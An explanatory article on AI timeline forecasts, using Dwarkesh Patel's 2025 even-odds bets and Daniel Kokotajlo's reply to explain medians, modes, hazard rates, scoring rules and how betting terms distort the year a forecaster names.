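# Probability distributions over AI timelines and even-odds bets on milestone years

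## What an AI timeline states, and the 50/50 bets of June 2025

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Researchers, forecasting groups and commentators publish these forecasts, and other people use them to plan careers, research and policy. Because nobody knows the dates, a full timeline spreads probability over many years. In conversation, people usually give a single year instead. They choose that year in several different ways and often don't say how.

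### The terms

Every timeline needs a milestone, meaning the capability or effect whose arrival the forecaster is predicting. Many forecasters use artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds, or superintelligence, an AI far better than people at all of it. Both terms are vague, and two people who name different years for "AGI" may mean different things by it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, thinks the terms are useful anyway. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers on the plain can sensibly plan for the stretch inside the cloud, but once they are in the haze they will have trouble agreeing on when they entered it. Some forecasters use a more precise definition. In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of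 knowledge-work jobs.

Once the milestone is fixed, the forecaster gives a probability to each year in which it might arrive and to the possibility that it never does. These probabilities add up to 100% and form the timeline distribution. The yearly probability is the probability given to a single year.

Cumulative probability is the chance that the milestone has arrived by a given date, found by adding up the counters in all the boxes up to then. The median year is the box where that count reaches fifty, and the modal year is the box with the tallest pile. The 80% interval runs from the box with the tenth counter to the box with the ninetieth, which leaves a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one or none. In symbols, if F(t) is the cumulative probability at the end of year t, the yearly probability is F(t) − F(t−1), the median is the first year in which F reaches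 0.5, and F levels off at 1 minus the probability of "never". If the "never" box holds more than ten counters, the 80% interval has no end date, and if it holds more than fifty, there is no median year.

Ord works through a real case. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress from April 2025. His milestone here is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which his group, the AI Futures Project, calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In the version Ord discusses, from 2026, the tallest pile stood at 2028, yet only 27 of the hundred counters lay in that box or before it. The median was 2030. The 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also sorts the same counters by US presidential term: 28 in the present term, 35 in the next, 13 in the one after that, and 24 spread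 over everything later. The mode comes before the median because the distribution leans to one side. Arrival can't happen in the past, so the near side is short and steep, while the far side trails off over decades. (Kokotajlo has since moved earlier. He and his co-authors, in a November 2026 post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027.)

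Confusing the mode with the median has led to misreporting. In January 2026, AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Washington Post had compared the group's old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median, as if he had moved from one to the other. This made his change of mind look bigger than it was. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently, which made the mistake easy to make.

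Most people publish only a few points from their distribution. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He therefore puts 25% on the seven years after 2027 and another 25% on the eleven years after that, so his average yearly probability drops from about 3.6% to about 2.3%. The remaining 25% covers AGI arriving after 2045 or never. The three numbers don't determine how he divides that 25%, his modal year or his 80% interval.

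Estimating probabilities for years a forecaster did not mention can misrepresent the forecast. In a 2023 review of ten older forecasts, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, fitted a smooth curve wherever a forecaster had given only a few points, so that it could compare all ten. One forecaster, Holden Karnofsky, had given transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted its curve to the 2060 and 2100 figures and got 24% by 2030, much more than most readers would infer from Karnofsky's own words. Epoch AI warned that the curve would miss important parts of what he believed.

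The same review shows that much of a forecast's probability can fall after the dates readers care about. One model, which treats AI research as a long run of failed trials and estimates how likely the next trials are to succeed, gave only a 20% chance by 2100. Its median is after 2100, and a table of cumulative probabilities that ends in that year does not show how much of the remaining 80% is for the 2200s and how much is for "never". Another model, which estimates the computing power needed to match the brain or its evolution, gave 47% by 2050 and a median of 2052.

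Disagreement is easiest to measure when two people give a cumulative probability for the same milestone and the same date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo and the economist-minded forecaster Ege Erdil by reporting their probabilities for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement.) Erdil gives this about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Both men said this was not a huge difference. Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, sounds much further from Kokotajlo's view, but it is for a different milestone.

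### Patel's three statements

Dwarkesh Patel, who reported that conversation, hosts a podcast on which he interviews AI researchers. By mid-2025 his guests' estimates for AGI ranged from two years to twenty, and on 2 June he set out his own in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). The essay argues mainly that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lack what he calls continual learning, meaning that they do not get better at a job by doing it, as an employee does. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more building small tools to tidy his transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the models five out of ten at such work. Users can always write longer instructions, but Patel likens that to a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and hands the next pupil a page of notes.

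Patel wrote that his probability distributions are "super wide", and that it therefore still makes sense to prepare for a misaligned superintelligence in 2028, meaning one whose aims conflict with those of the people who built it. He gave no percentages. Ord reports that Patel also reproduced an illustrative curve by Benjamin Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, as a fair picture of his own uncertainty. The case for preparing depends only on how likely the early dates are, so someone who gives 2028 a one-in-ten chance has a reason to prepare for it even if their median is decades away.

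He then named two years at which he would take a 50/50 bet. For 2028 the milestone is an AI that does his small business's taxes end to end, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The AI has to chase receipts across websites, email people for missing invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. Two researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him to expect something like this by the end of 2026. He said he would bet against them, partly because developers have no large store of recorded computer use to train on, and partly because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could check whether it had succeeded. He weighed these problems against the growing supply of computing power and researchers. He guessed that AI's computer skills were about where its language skills had been with GPT-2, and OpenAI had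 needed four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The analogy is loose, since four years from June 2025 would be the middle of 2029 rather than 2028.

The 2032 milestone is an AI that can learn any white-collar work by doing it, as naturally and quickly as a person would. Patel's example is an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human hire would. He saw no obvious way to build this into current models, but GPT-1 had come out only seven years before he wrote, and he thought another seven years was plenty of time to find one. (In late November 2026, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still said of GPT-6 that "it can't be my video editor".) He did not consider 2032 a cautious date. Copies of such an AI could pool what each learned in different jobs, and he expected this to amount to an intelligence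 explosion even without further improvements to the underlying algorithms.

Patel's last statement concerns the shape of the distribution. "AGI timelines are very lognormal", he wrote, and "It's either this decade or bust." In a lognormal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the probability climbs quickly to a peak and then declines slowly over a long tail. He clarified in brackets that by "bust" he meant a lower probability per year after this decade. He based this on computing power. Developers had been raising the amount they use to train leading models more than fourfold a year, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by about a thousand. Patel argued that chips, electricity and the share of GDP that training consumes all rule out such growth much beyond 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers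 would already have found the easy ones. So if the milestones in his two bets arrived late, he thought the world might stay fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo replied in the comments under the June 2025 post that he thought about these things in basically the same way as Patel, and that their timelines mostly agreed. His median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, which implied early 2028 for the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027*. He considered this roughly the same milestone as Patel's tax-preparing AI. He allowed that the coder might correspond to month-long tasks and Patel's AI to week-long ones, but he thought this would shift the date by less than a year, given how fast the length of tasks AI could manage was then growing.

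The near-agreement also depends on what "2028" means. Patel wrote only the year, and Kokotajlo read it as the end of 2028. When the AI Futures Project later charted Kokotajlo's own past forecasts, it treated a year given without a month as the middle of that year. The two readings differ by six months, which is a large part of the gap between the two men on this milestone.

Patel and Kokotajlo did differ on when AI would learn on the job. Patel gave it a 50% chance by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave it 50% by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's argument rested on the order in which he expected advances to come, not on a special theory of how machines would learn on the job. He said algorithmic progress would speed up once AI could outdo human programmers, and again once AI took over AI research entirely. An invention that feels as if it belongs in 2032 would then arrive later in the same year that AI outdid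 human programmers. *AI 2027* describes on-the-job learning as developing gradually, with developers retraining the model on fresh data from real work every week and eventually every day, clumsily at first and more elegantly by the middle of 2027.

Kokotajlo and Patel disagree mainly about how closely the dates of the two milestones are linked. Kokotajlo expects the coding milestone to lead to the learning milestone within months, so if the first slips to 2031, the second slips too. Patel treats learning as a separate obstacle with its own schedule, so AI could do his taxes for years before anyone removed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, sided with Kokotajlo on this point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, arguing that if an AI can do the taxes in 2028, then 2029 and 2030 already "look pretty weird". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt came out closer to Patel,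 with medians of roughly 2032 for "things going crazy", a third and much vaguer milestone. But he doubted Patel's diagnosis. He thinks current training methods can already produce something like human learning, only less efficiently, because models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example.

### The questions that follow

Patel's post puts three habits of forecasters side by side, and each of them raises a question.

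A forecaster who describes their distribution only as "super wide" gives readers no numbers they can use to decide whether to prepare for 2028. An 80% interval or the probability of reaching the milestone by the end of that year would help, but both are harder to remember than a single date, and a reader may take them for a refusal to answer.

Mowshowitz was inclined to take the other side of both bets, if Patel meant the end of the year, and said that the terms of the 2032 bet still needed working out. But if 2028 is Patel's median, he should be equally willing to bet on or against arrival by then, so he has no side for Mowshowitz to oppose. Mowshowitz presumably meant that he expected the milestones sooner. A median also doesn't determine the rest of a distribution, so two people who both say 2032 may assign very different probabilities to arrival by 2028.

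Whether the chance of AGI per year falls after 2030 may depend on what "chance per year" means. For 2035, it can mean the probability that a forecaster assigns today to AGI arriving that year, or the probability that AGI arrives that year if it hasn't arrived earlier. Patel's slogan also fits poorly with his own bet. If AGI requires the ability to learn on the job, as his argument suggests, then AGI by 2030 can't be more likely than that ability by 2030, to which he gives at most an even chance. At least half of his probability would then be on AGI arriving after the decade he calls decisive, or never.

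## What a single year or an even-odds bet reveals about a forecast

Patel's even-odds year of 2032 and his description of the curve as "lognormal" don't determine its width. Without the width, we can't calculate the probability he gives to 2028 or 2045. An assumed width can illustrate how much the even-odds year leaves open.

### One forecast, several years

Suppose a forecaster in mid-2025 thinks that the wait for some milestone is lognormal, with a median of 7 years and a sigma of 0.8. Sigma is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. Adding 0.8 to a logarithm multiplies the number itself by about 2.2, so roughly two thirds of the probability lies between 7 ÷ 2.2 and 7 × 2.2 years, or about 3 and 16 years. The usual formulas for a lognormal curve then give these figures:

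| Summary | Waiting time in years | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the 80% interval | 7 × e^(−1.025) = 2.5 | end of 2027 |
| Mode | 7 × e^(−0.64) = 3.7 | early 2029 |
| Median | 7 | mid-2032 |
| Mean | 7 × e^(0.32) = 9.6 | early 2035 |
| End of the 80% interval | 7 × e^(1.025) = 19.5 | end of 2044 |

This forecaster could honestly answer "when?" with 2029 (the mode), 2032 (the median) or 2035 (the mean), since all three come from the same forecast. Only about 21% of the probability lies before the mode, while 66% lies before the mean, because a small chance of very long waits pulls the average up. A slight change of mind would also move the modal year without changing much else, because the forecast gives 9.4% to 2028, 9.7% to 2029 and 9.1% to 2030.

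People rarely say which of these they mean. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short forum post, suggests that most probably mean the median, since forecasting sites and surveys that define their terms usually ask for it. One reader replied that he usually thinks of the mode, and that this makes timelines look shorter.

The choice also affects who looks like a good forecaster afterwards. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated daily predictions of a very volatile asset's value. A statistician who knew how the values arose gave the true mean for each day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. Over 100,000 days the pessimist had the smallest average absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, because most values fell far below the mean. The statistician had by far the smallest average squared error. Absolute error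 favours forecasters who give the median, and squared error favours those who give the mean. Our forecaster's best answer is therefore mid-2032 if the fine is a dollar for each year of error, early 2035 if the fine grows with the square of the error, and 2029 if there is a prize only for the exact calendar year. Gneiting advises telling forecasters the penalty beforehand or asking them for a particular summary, such as the median.

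A chance that the milestone never arrives also complicates the mean. If the forecaster treats "never" as an infinitely long wait, even a 1% chance of it makes the mean infinite. If "never" is not a date at all, it has no value to average, so the mean is undefined. The forecaster can still average over the cases in which the milestone does arrive, which gives early 2035 again, but should state that the average covers only those cases.

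The median works better when a forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive, provided the probability of "never", q, is below 50%. If the remaining probability is spread along the same curve as before, the median is the date by which the original cumulative probability reaches 0.5 ÷ (1 − q). It moves from mid-2032 to spring 2033 when q is 10%, to mid-2034 when q is 20%, and to the second half of 2040 when q is 40%. When q is exactly 50%, the cumulative probability approaches one half but never reaches it, and when q is higher it levels off below one half, so no median exists in either case. The peak of the curve stays in early 2029 whatever the value of q, so a forecaster who thinks the milestone will probably never arrive can still name 2029 as the likeliest year for it.

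### What a bare "2032" leaves out

Even a clearly labelled median is imprecise if it gives only a year, as Patel's "2028" does. In his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, he put 2032 seven years away, which suggests the middle of the year. In the example, the cumulative probability is 46% at the start of 2032, 50% in the middle and 53% at the end, which is a tolerable range. The range is wider for a nearer date. With a median in mid-2028 and the same sigma, the probability rises from 41% at the start of 2028 to 58% at the end, so which side of the bet is better could depend on the unstated month.

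The width matters much more. Here are three forecasters who all give mid-2032 as their median:

| Sigma | Mode | Mean | 80% interval | Chance by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | late 2031 | late 2032 | early 2030 to late 2035 | 1% |
| 0.8 | early 2029 | early 2035 | end of 2027 to end of 2044 | 19% |
| 1.5 | early 2026 | early 2047 | mid-2026 to 2073 | 32% |

All three would say "2032", though anyone deciding whether to prepare for 2028 needs the last column.

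### Why the ideal bettor doesn't care which side to take

Let F(d) be the forecaster's cumulative probability for date d, and suppose each side stakes $100. A forecaster who bets that the milestone will arrive by d expects to gain 100 × F(d) − 100 × (1 − F(d)) = 100 × (2F(d) − 1) dollars. In the example, the forecaster expects to lose $24 if the deadline is the end of 2030 and to gain $30 if it is the end of 2034. If the deadline is the median date, the expected gain is zero on both sides of the bet, so the forecaster should be indifferent between them.

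Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability on this idea in the 1920s and 1930s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains it, your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 unit if the event happens. An even-odds bet is a ticket that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar. De Finetti looks for the price of a ticket on a given event, but someone who names a year for a 50/50 bet already has the price and is looking for the date.

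De Finetti also described a way to keep forecasters honest, which *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (2018) retells with a Ms. A and a Mr. B. Mr. B states the odds, then Ms. A sets the stake and picks her side, much as one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. If our forecaster pretends that the even-odds date is the end of 2030, an opponent can bet against arrival by then and leave the forecaster with an expected loss of $24. The forecaster can avoid that expected loss by naming the true median.

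Even a sincere even-odds bet fixes only one point on the curve, F(d) = 0.5. All three forecasters in the table would accept the same bet and be indifferent between its two sides. A bet at different odds on another date would distinguish them. If a forecaster also thinks it fair to stake $19 against $81 on arrival by the end of 2028, and the curve is lognormal, then sigma must be about 0.8. Lognormality is a big assumption, because two points can't show whether the curve has a long tail, a second peak or a lot of probability on "never".

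### Scoring the whole distribution

A scoring rule can test more than one point of a forecast distribution. It is a formula that calculates a penalty from the stated distribution and the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule strictly proper if forecasters can minimize their expected penalty only by stating exactly what they believe. Two strictly proper rules suit timeline forecasts.

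The logarithmic score is −log p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2 the penalty comes in bits, and halving p adds one bit. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes every possible date in turn. It compares the forecaster's cumulative probability with the truth, which is 0 before the arrival and 1 from then on, squares the gap and adds up the squares:

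CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here y is the date the milestone arrives, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if it has arrived by date x and 0 if it hasn't. For a timeline, the CRPS is measured in years. It needs a distribution with a finite mean, so giving any probability to "never" also makes it unusable, unless the scorers agree to stop adding at some date such as 2100.

The next table shows both scores for the forecasters with sigmas of 0.8 (wide) and 0.3 (narrow), assuming the milestone arrives in the middle of the year. Lower scores are better.

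| Year of arrival | Log score, wide | Log score, narrow | CRPS, wide | CRPS, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3.4 bits | 6.6 bits | 2.77 years | 3.09 years |
| 2029 | 3.4 bits | 4.1 bits | 2.16 years | 2.12 years |
| 2032 | 3.8 bits | 2.4 bits | 1.43 years | 0.50 years |

The two scores rank the forecasters differently when the outcome is 2029. The wide forecaster gave that year 9.7% and the narrow one only 6%, so the wide one does better on the log score. The narrow one does slightly better on the CRPS, which also counts how close the rest of the probability was to the outcome. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that this can happen on average as well as in single cases. When outcomes follow a standard bell curve, and one forecaster's curve is too wide and the other's too narrow by the same factor, the wide curve does better on the log score and the narrow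 one on the CRPS.

Du objects to the CRPS because its penalty is always smallest when the outcome falls at the forecaster's median, even if the forecaster had thought that outcome impossible. This could matter for anyone who takes "this decade or bust" literally. Someone who puts half their probability before 2030, half after 2045 and none between would get their best possible CRPS but an infinitely bad log score if the milestone arrived in 2037. Du recommends always including the log score. However, the log score gives no credit for a near miss, which is a weakness for timelines. A forecaster who put all their probability on 2032 gets the same infinite penalty for January 2033 as for 2090. As Du notes, the CRPS of a forecast that is only a date is the size of the error. If the milestone arrived in mid-2029, a forecaster who had said only "mid-2032" would score 3 years, worse than both of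 the people who gave that median with a spread around it.

None of this helps much with a milestone that arrives only once. Suppose a reader trusts the wide and the narrow forecaster equally, and the milestone arrives in 2028. The wide forecaster gave that year about nine times the probability that the narrow forecaster did, so the reader should favour the wide forecast by about nine to one. An arrival in 2032 would favour the narrow forecast by less than three to one. If the reader learns only who won an even-odds bet at their shared median, the reader should still trust both equally, because both gave that result a 50% probability.

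For this reason Waghmare and Ziegel compare forecasters by their average scores over many forecasts. The number required is large. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, simulates a perfect forecaster, who always gives the true probability of a yes-or-no event, and compares it with others whose probabilities include random errors. A forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one in about 24% of simulated 50-question tournaments. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test would detect the difference less than half the time. The simulated questions were independent, but AI milestones tend to arrive early or late together, so 100 questions about them provide less evidence than 100 unrelated ones.

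### If money is worth less after arrival

So far we have assumed that the bettor values a dollar equally whether or not the milestone arrives. That is a reasonable simplification for most bets, but it may be badly wrong for a bet on superintelligence, because if superintelligence arrives, the bettor may be dead or so well off that another hundred dollars makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme case from August 1999, when a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended during a solar eclipse.

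Suppose a dollar after arrival is worth a fraction m of a dollar otherwise. A forecaster who bets $1 on arrival wins something worth m with probability p and loses a full dollar with probability 1 − p. The bet is fair when p × m = 1 − p, which gives

p = 1 / (1 + m).

With m = 1 this is 50%, as before. With m = 0.5 it is 67%, which the example forecaster reaches in spring 2035. So someone whose median is mid-2032 will honestly name 2035 as their even-odds year, and a reader who takes 2035 for the median will think them three years more sceptical than they are. The same equation applies to the person on the other side of the bet, because losing money matters little in a world of plenty.

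| Value of a dollar after arrival (m) | Probability needed | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | mid-2030 |
| 1 | 50% | mid-2032 |
| 0.5 | 67% | spring 2035 |
| 0.25 | 80% | early 2039 |
| 0.1 | 91% | late 2045 |
| 0 | 100% | none |

The top row is for people who expect to need money more after arrival, for instance because they will have lost their wages and have only savings. I think this is a plausible case, and it moves the named year in the opposite direction.

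Betting choices can reveal someone's beliefs only if we assume that money is worth the same to them in every outcome, as Tsakas (2022) explains in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*. His example is a woman who gives her paralysed husband a 10% chance of recovering. She would enjoy money more if he were well enough to share it, so her bets reflect both how likely she thinks recovery is and how much she would value the winnings. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory relies on the assumption, admitted in a letter that the problem was serious and said he would live with it until something better came along.

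Tsakas proposes a way around this problem. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which pill he took, so her bets about the pill avoid the problem. If she puts the chance of the placebo at 25% if he recovers and at about 56% if he doesn't, she must believe he has a 30% chance of recovery with the drug and the 10% chance she believed all along with the placebo. A similar method for AI would need a side question with known odds that bears on arrival. The bettor would also still have to care somewhat about money after arrival, so the method fails at m = 0.

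### Other ways the named year drifts

Risk-averse people will refuse both sides of some even-odds bets. A bettor whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics, needs a 52.5% chance of winning to stake a tenth of their wealth at even odds, and a 63% chance to stake half. With half their wealth at stake, our forecaster would bet on arrival only for deadlines after the summer of 2034 and against it only for deadlines before late 2030, and would refuse both sides for the years between. De Finetti suggested keeping the stakes small, but people may not bother with small bets, as Ramsey pointed out.

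Locking up the stakes has a similar effect. Suppose a third party holds both stakes until the deadline, seven years away, and pays no interest. Each dollar could have grown to $1.41 at 5% a year, and the winner gets $2 for each dollar they staked, so each side needs a 70% chance of winning to break even. Two people who put the milestone's probability at 40% and 60% would both decline the bet, because each sees only a 60% chance of winning.

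The risk that the other side won't pay is easier to handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* reports the view that a fair price measures the chance that the event happens and the prize is paid, which may be much lower than the chance of the event alone. If the believer puts the chance of being paid after arrival at r, m in the formula becomes r × m. With m = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the probability needed rises to 71%, and the named date moves later, to mid-2036.

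Vague resolution criteria have a similar effect. Patel's AI for 2032 has to learn as "easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". A forecaster who thinks this AI has arrived might expect only an 80% chance that a judge would agree. To have a 50% chance of winning, the forecaster needs a date by which they think the AI is 62.5% likely to have arrived. That moves the even-odds date to mid-2034, though neither party has changed their mind about AI.

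What a bet reveals also depends on the opponent. De Finetti's device works best when Mr. B doesn't know what Ms. A thinks. Suppose our forecaster knows that the only likely taker is a sceptic with a median of 2045. They can name mid-2038, confident that the sceptic will bet against arrival by then, and expect to win 78% of the time. Someone who offers a bet to all comers faces a different problem, because the people who accept may know something the forecaster doesn't. If an engineer who works on the relevant system eagerly takes the other side, the forecaster should probably revise their estimate before agreeing to the bet. Ramsey noticed that placing a bet can change the bettor's opinion, and finding a taker can change it too.

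### Paying the believer first

Some of these problems go away if the sceptic pays at the start. In a post for Econlib (2012), the economist Garett Jones called this an "uninsurance policy", in which the person who expects disaster collects the premium now and pays out only if things turn out fine. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that "the optimist prepays the pessimist." Caplan (2017) announced a bet of this form with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on his blog.

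The terms both sides would accept depend on the interest rate and their two probabilities. In a simple case, the sceptic gives the believer $1 today and gets back R dollars in five years if the milestone hasn't arrived by then. At 5% interest, the $1 would have grown to 1.05⁵ = $1.276 in a bank. The sceptic gives arrival a 10% chance and so expects to get back 0.9 × R, which is more than $1.276 if R is above 1.276 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.42. The believer gives arrival a 50% chance and so expects to repay 0.5 × R, which is less than $1.276 if R is below 1.276 ÷ 0.5, or about 2.55. Both would therefore accept any R between 1.42 and 2.55. In general, R must lie between 1.276 ÷ (1 − q) and 1.276 ÷ (1 − p), where q is the sceptic's probability and p the believer's, so some bet is possible whenever p is higher than q. The forecaster in the long example gives 34% by mid-2030 and would agree to repay at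 most 1.93 times the sum.

Nobody has to collect a debt after the end of the world, which is the attraction. But the believer's limit of 2.55 still assumes that money keeps its value after arrival. Compare the bet with an ordinary bank loan at the same 5%. The loan costs the believer $1.276 whatever happens, though if the milestone has arrived those dollars matter only m times as much. The bet costs R, and only if nothing has happened. So the bet is better than the loan if

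R < 1.276 × (1 + m × p / (1 − p)).

For a believer at 50%, the limit is 2.55 when m = 1 and 1.91 when m = 0.5. Once m drops below about 0.11, the limit is under the 1.42 that the sceptic requires, so no deal is possible. Someone who is sure that money will be worthless after arrival would do better to borrow from a bank. Prepayment looks better if the bank charges more interest. At 15%, the same loan would cost $2.01 after five years, and the sceptic's terms can be cheaper than that.

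Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply the borrowing argument to whole markets. If investors expected transformative AI soon, they would want to save less and borrow more, and real interest rates would be higher than they are. The economists take the low rates as a sign that investors don't expect transformative AI within ten years, and they point out that anyone who disagrees can borrow cheaply now. They also suggest betting on a rise in rates, but an investor who is right might have little time to spend the winnings.

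The sceptic has to trust the believer to repay, which Jones thought was the hard part. For $1 handed over today and repaid after twelve years, he suggested $2 if the believer could put up collateral and perhaps $4 otherwise, or about 6% and 12% a year. In the five-year example, a sceptic who expects an 80% chance of being repaid when repayment is due needs R to be at least 1.77. Collateral would reassure the sceptic, but it defeats much of the purpose for the believer, who has no extra money to spend before the end if the whole repayment has to be set aside in advance.

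Suppose two people sign a five-year bet at double the money. If a dollar is worth the same to both of them in every outcome, the believer must put the probability of arrival above 36% and the sceptic must put it below. If the believer expects money to be worth half as much after arrival and could have taken the bank loan instead, the believer must put the probability above 53% to sign.

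## Whether the chance per year falls after 2030

In his June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel wrote that after 2030 "the yearly probability of AGI craters". He could have meant the probability that AGI arrives in a given year, or the probability that it arrives that year given that it hasn't arrived already. In an ordinary lognormal forecast, the first falls by three quarters during the 2030s while the second barely changes.

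### Two kinds of chance per year

The yearly probability, as judged today, is F(t) − F(t−1), where F(t) is again the cumulative probability at the end of year t. The hazard rate is the chance that the milestone arrives in year t if it hasn't arrived before then:

hazard rate = (F(t) − F(t−1)) ÷ (1 − F(t−1))

The yearly probability is therefore the hazard rate multiplied by the chance that the milestone has not been reached when the year begins. For example, someone who rolls a die until a six comes up has a one-in-six chance on every roll. But before the first roll, the chance that the first six will come on the tenth is only about 3%, because a six will probably have come up sooner.

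These are the figures for the lognormal forecast used earlier, made in mid-2025 with a median of mid-2032 and a sigma of 0.8:

| Year | Chance the milestone is still outstanding | Yearly probability | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 90% | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| 2030 | 71% | 9.1% | 12.8% |
| 2032 | 54% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| 2035 | 35% | 4.5% | 12.9% |
| 2040 | 18% | 2.1% | 11.7% |
| 2050 | 6% | 0.6% | 9.6% |

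The yearly probability halves between 2030 and 2035, while the hazard rate stays the same. By 2040 the yearly probability is less than a quarter of its 2030 level, and the hazard rate has dropped by about one percentage point. Nearly all of the fall in yearly probability comes from the probability the forecaster has already assigned to earlier years. The forecaster doesn't think AGI becomes harder to reach after 2030. If it hasn't arrived by 2035, they will think it about as likely to arrive in the next twelve months as they would have in 2030.

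So a lognormal distribution doesn't by itself imply "this decade or bust". A much wider lognormal, with the same median and a sigma of 1.5, comes somewhat closer, because its hazard rate falls from 11.8% in 2026 to 8.4% in 2030 and 5.0% in 2040. But that decline is gradual, with no sharp drop at the end of the decade.

### A forecast that does mean "this decade or bust"

Patel's reasons concern conditions after 2030, such as the supply of chips, so his claim makes most sense as a claim about the hazard rate. A simple forecast of that kind has a hazard rate of 12% a year from 2026 to 2030 and 3% a year after that. The chance that the milestone has not been reached by the end of 2030 is then 0.88⁵, or 53%. That chance falls by 3% of its value each year afterward and reaches 50% in the autumn of 2032.

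| | Lognormal | Two rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2028 | 19% | 32% |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 38% | 47% |
| Median | mid-2032 | autumn 2032 |
| Chance by the end of 2040 | 84% | 61% |
| Chance by the end of 2050 | 95% | 71% |
| Date with 90% cumulative probability | end of 2044 | 2085 |
| Yearly probability, 2030 and then 2031 | 9.1%, 8.2% | 7.2%, 1.6% |

Both forecasters would name 2032 for a 50/50 bet, but they disagree by forty years about when arrival becomes 90% likely. One thinks the chance per year is as high in the 2030s as in the late 2020s, and the other thinks it falls sharply after 2030.

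The median is also sensitive to small changes in the early hazard rate when a forecast has that rate dropping sharply after 2030. Raising the early rate from 12% to 13% moves the median to the last days of 2030, while lowering it to 11% moves the median to the summer of 2034. A forecaster who expects such a drop could easily waver by a point in either direction from one week to the next, so the even-odds year is a poor summary of what they think. The chance by the end of 2030 changes much less. It is 50% with an early rate of 13%, 47% with 12%, and 44% with 11%.

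### When nothing happens

If the milestone hasn't arrived by some date s and the forecaster has learned nothing else, they should remove the years that have passed and rescale the remaining probabilities. The new median is the date at which the original cumulative probability, F, reaches (1 + F(s)) ÷ 2. In the lognormal example, F is 29% at the start of 2030, so the new median is the date at which F reaches 64.5%, in late 2034.

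The forecaster who said "2032" in 2025 will therefore say "late 2034" in 2030. The forecaster has made no mistake, although the date will seem to keep receding and critics may well say so. The median has moved by about two and a half years in four and a half years, so the expected wait has shortened from seven years to five.

The two-rate forecaster's median has to move much further, from autumn 2032 to summer 2049, if the milestone hasn't arrived by the start of 2030. If it still hasn't arrived a year later, their median is autumn 2053, while the lognormal forecaster's is late 2035. One way to check whether people who say "this decade or bust" mean it is to ask what they would predict if 2031 began without AGI. If they mean it, they should name a date decades away. Someone who answers "the mid-2030s" has a lognormal forecast or something like it.

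### Whether computing power has to slow down

Patel argued that the chance per year would fall sharply because training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, could not keep growing fourfold a year beyond about 2030. The growth has continued since he wrote. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, puts it at fivefold a year for leading language models. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year, measured since 2020.

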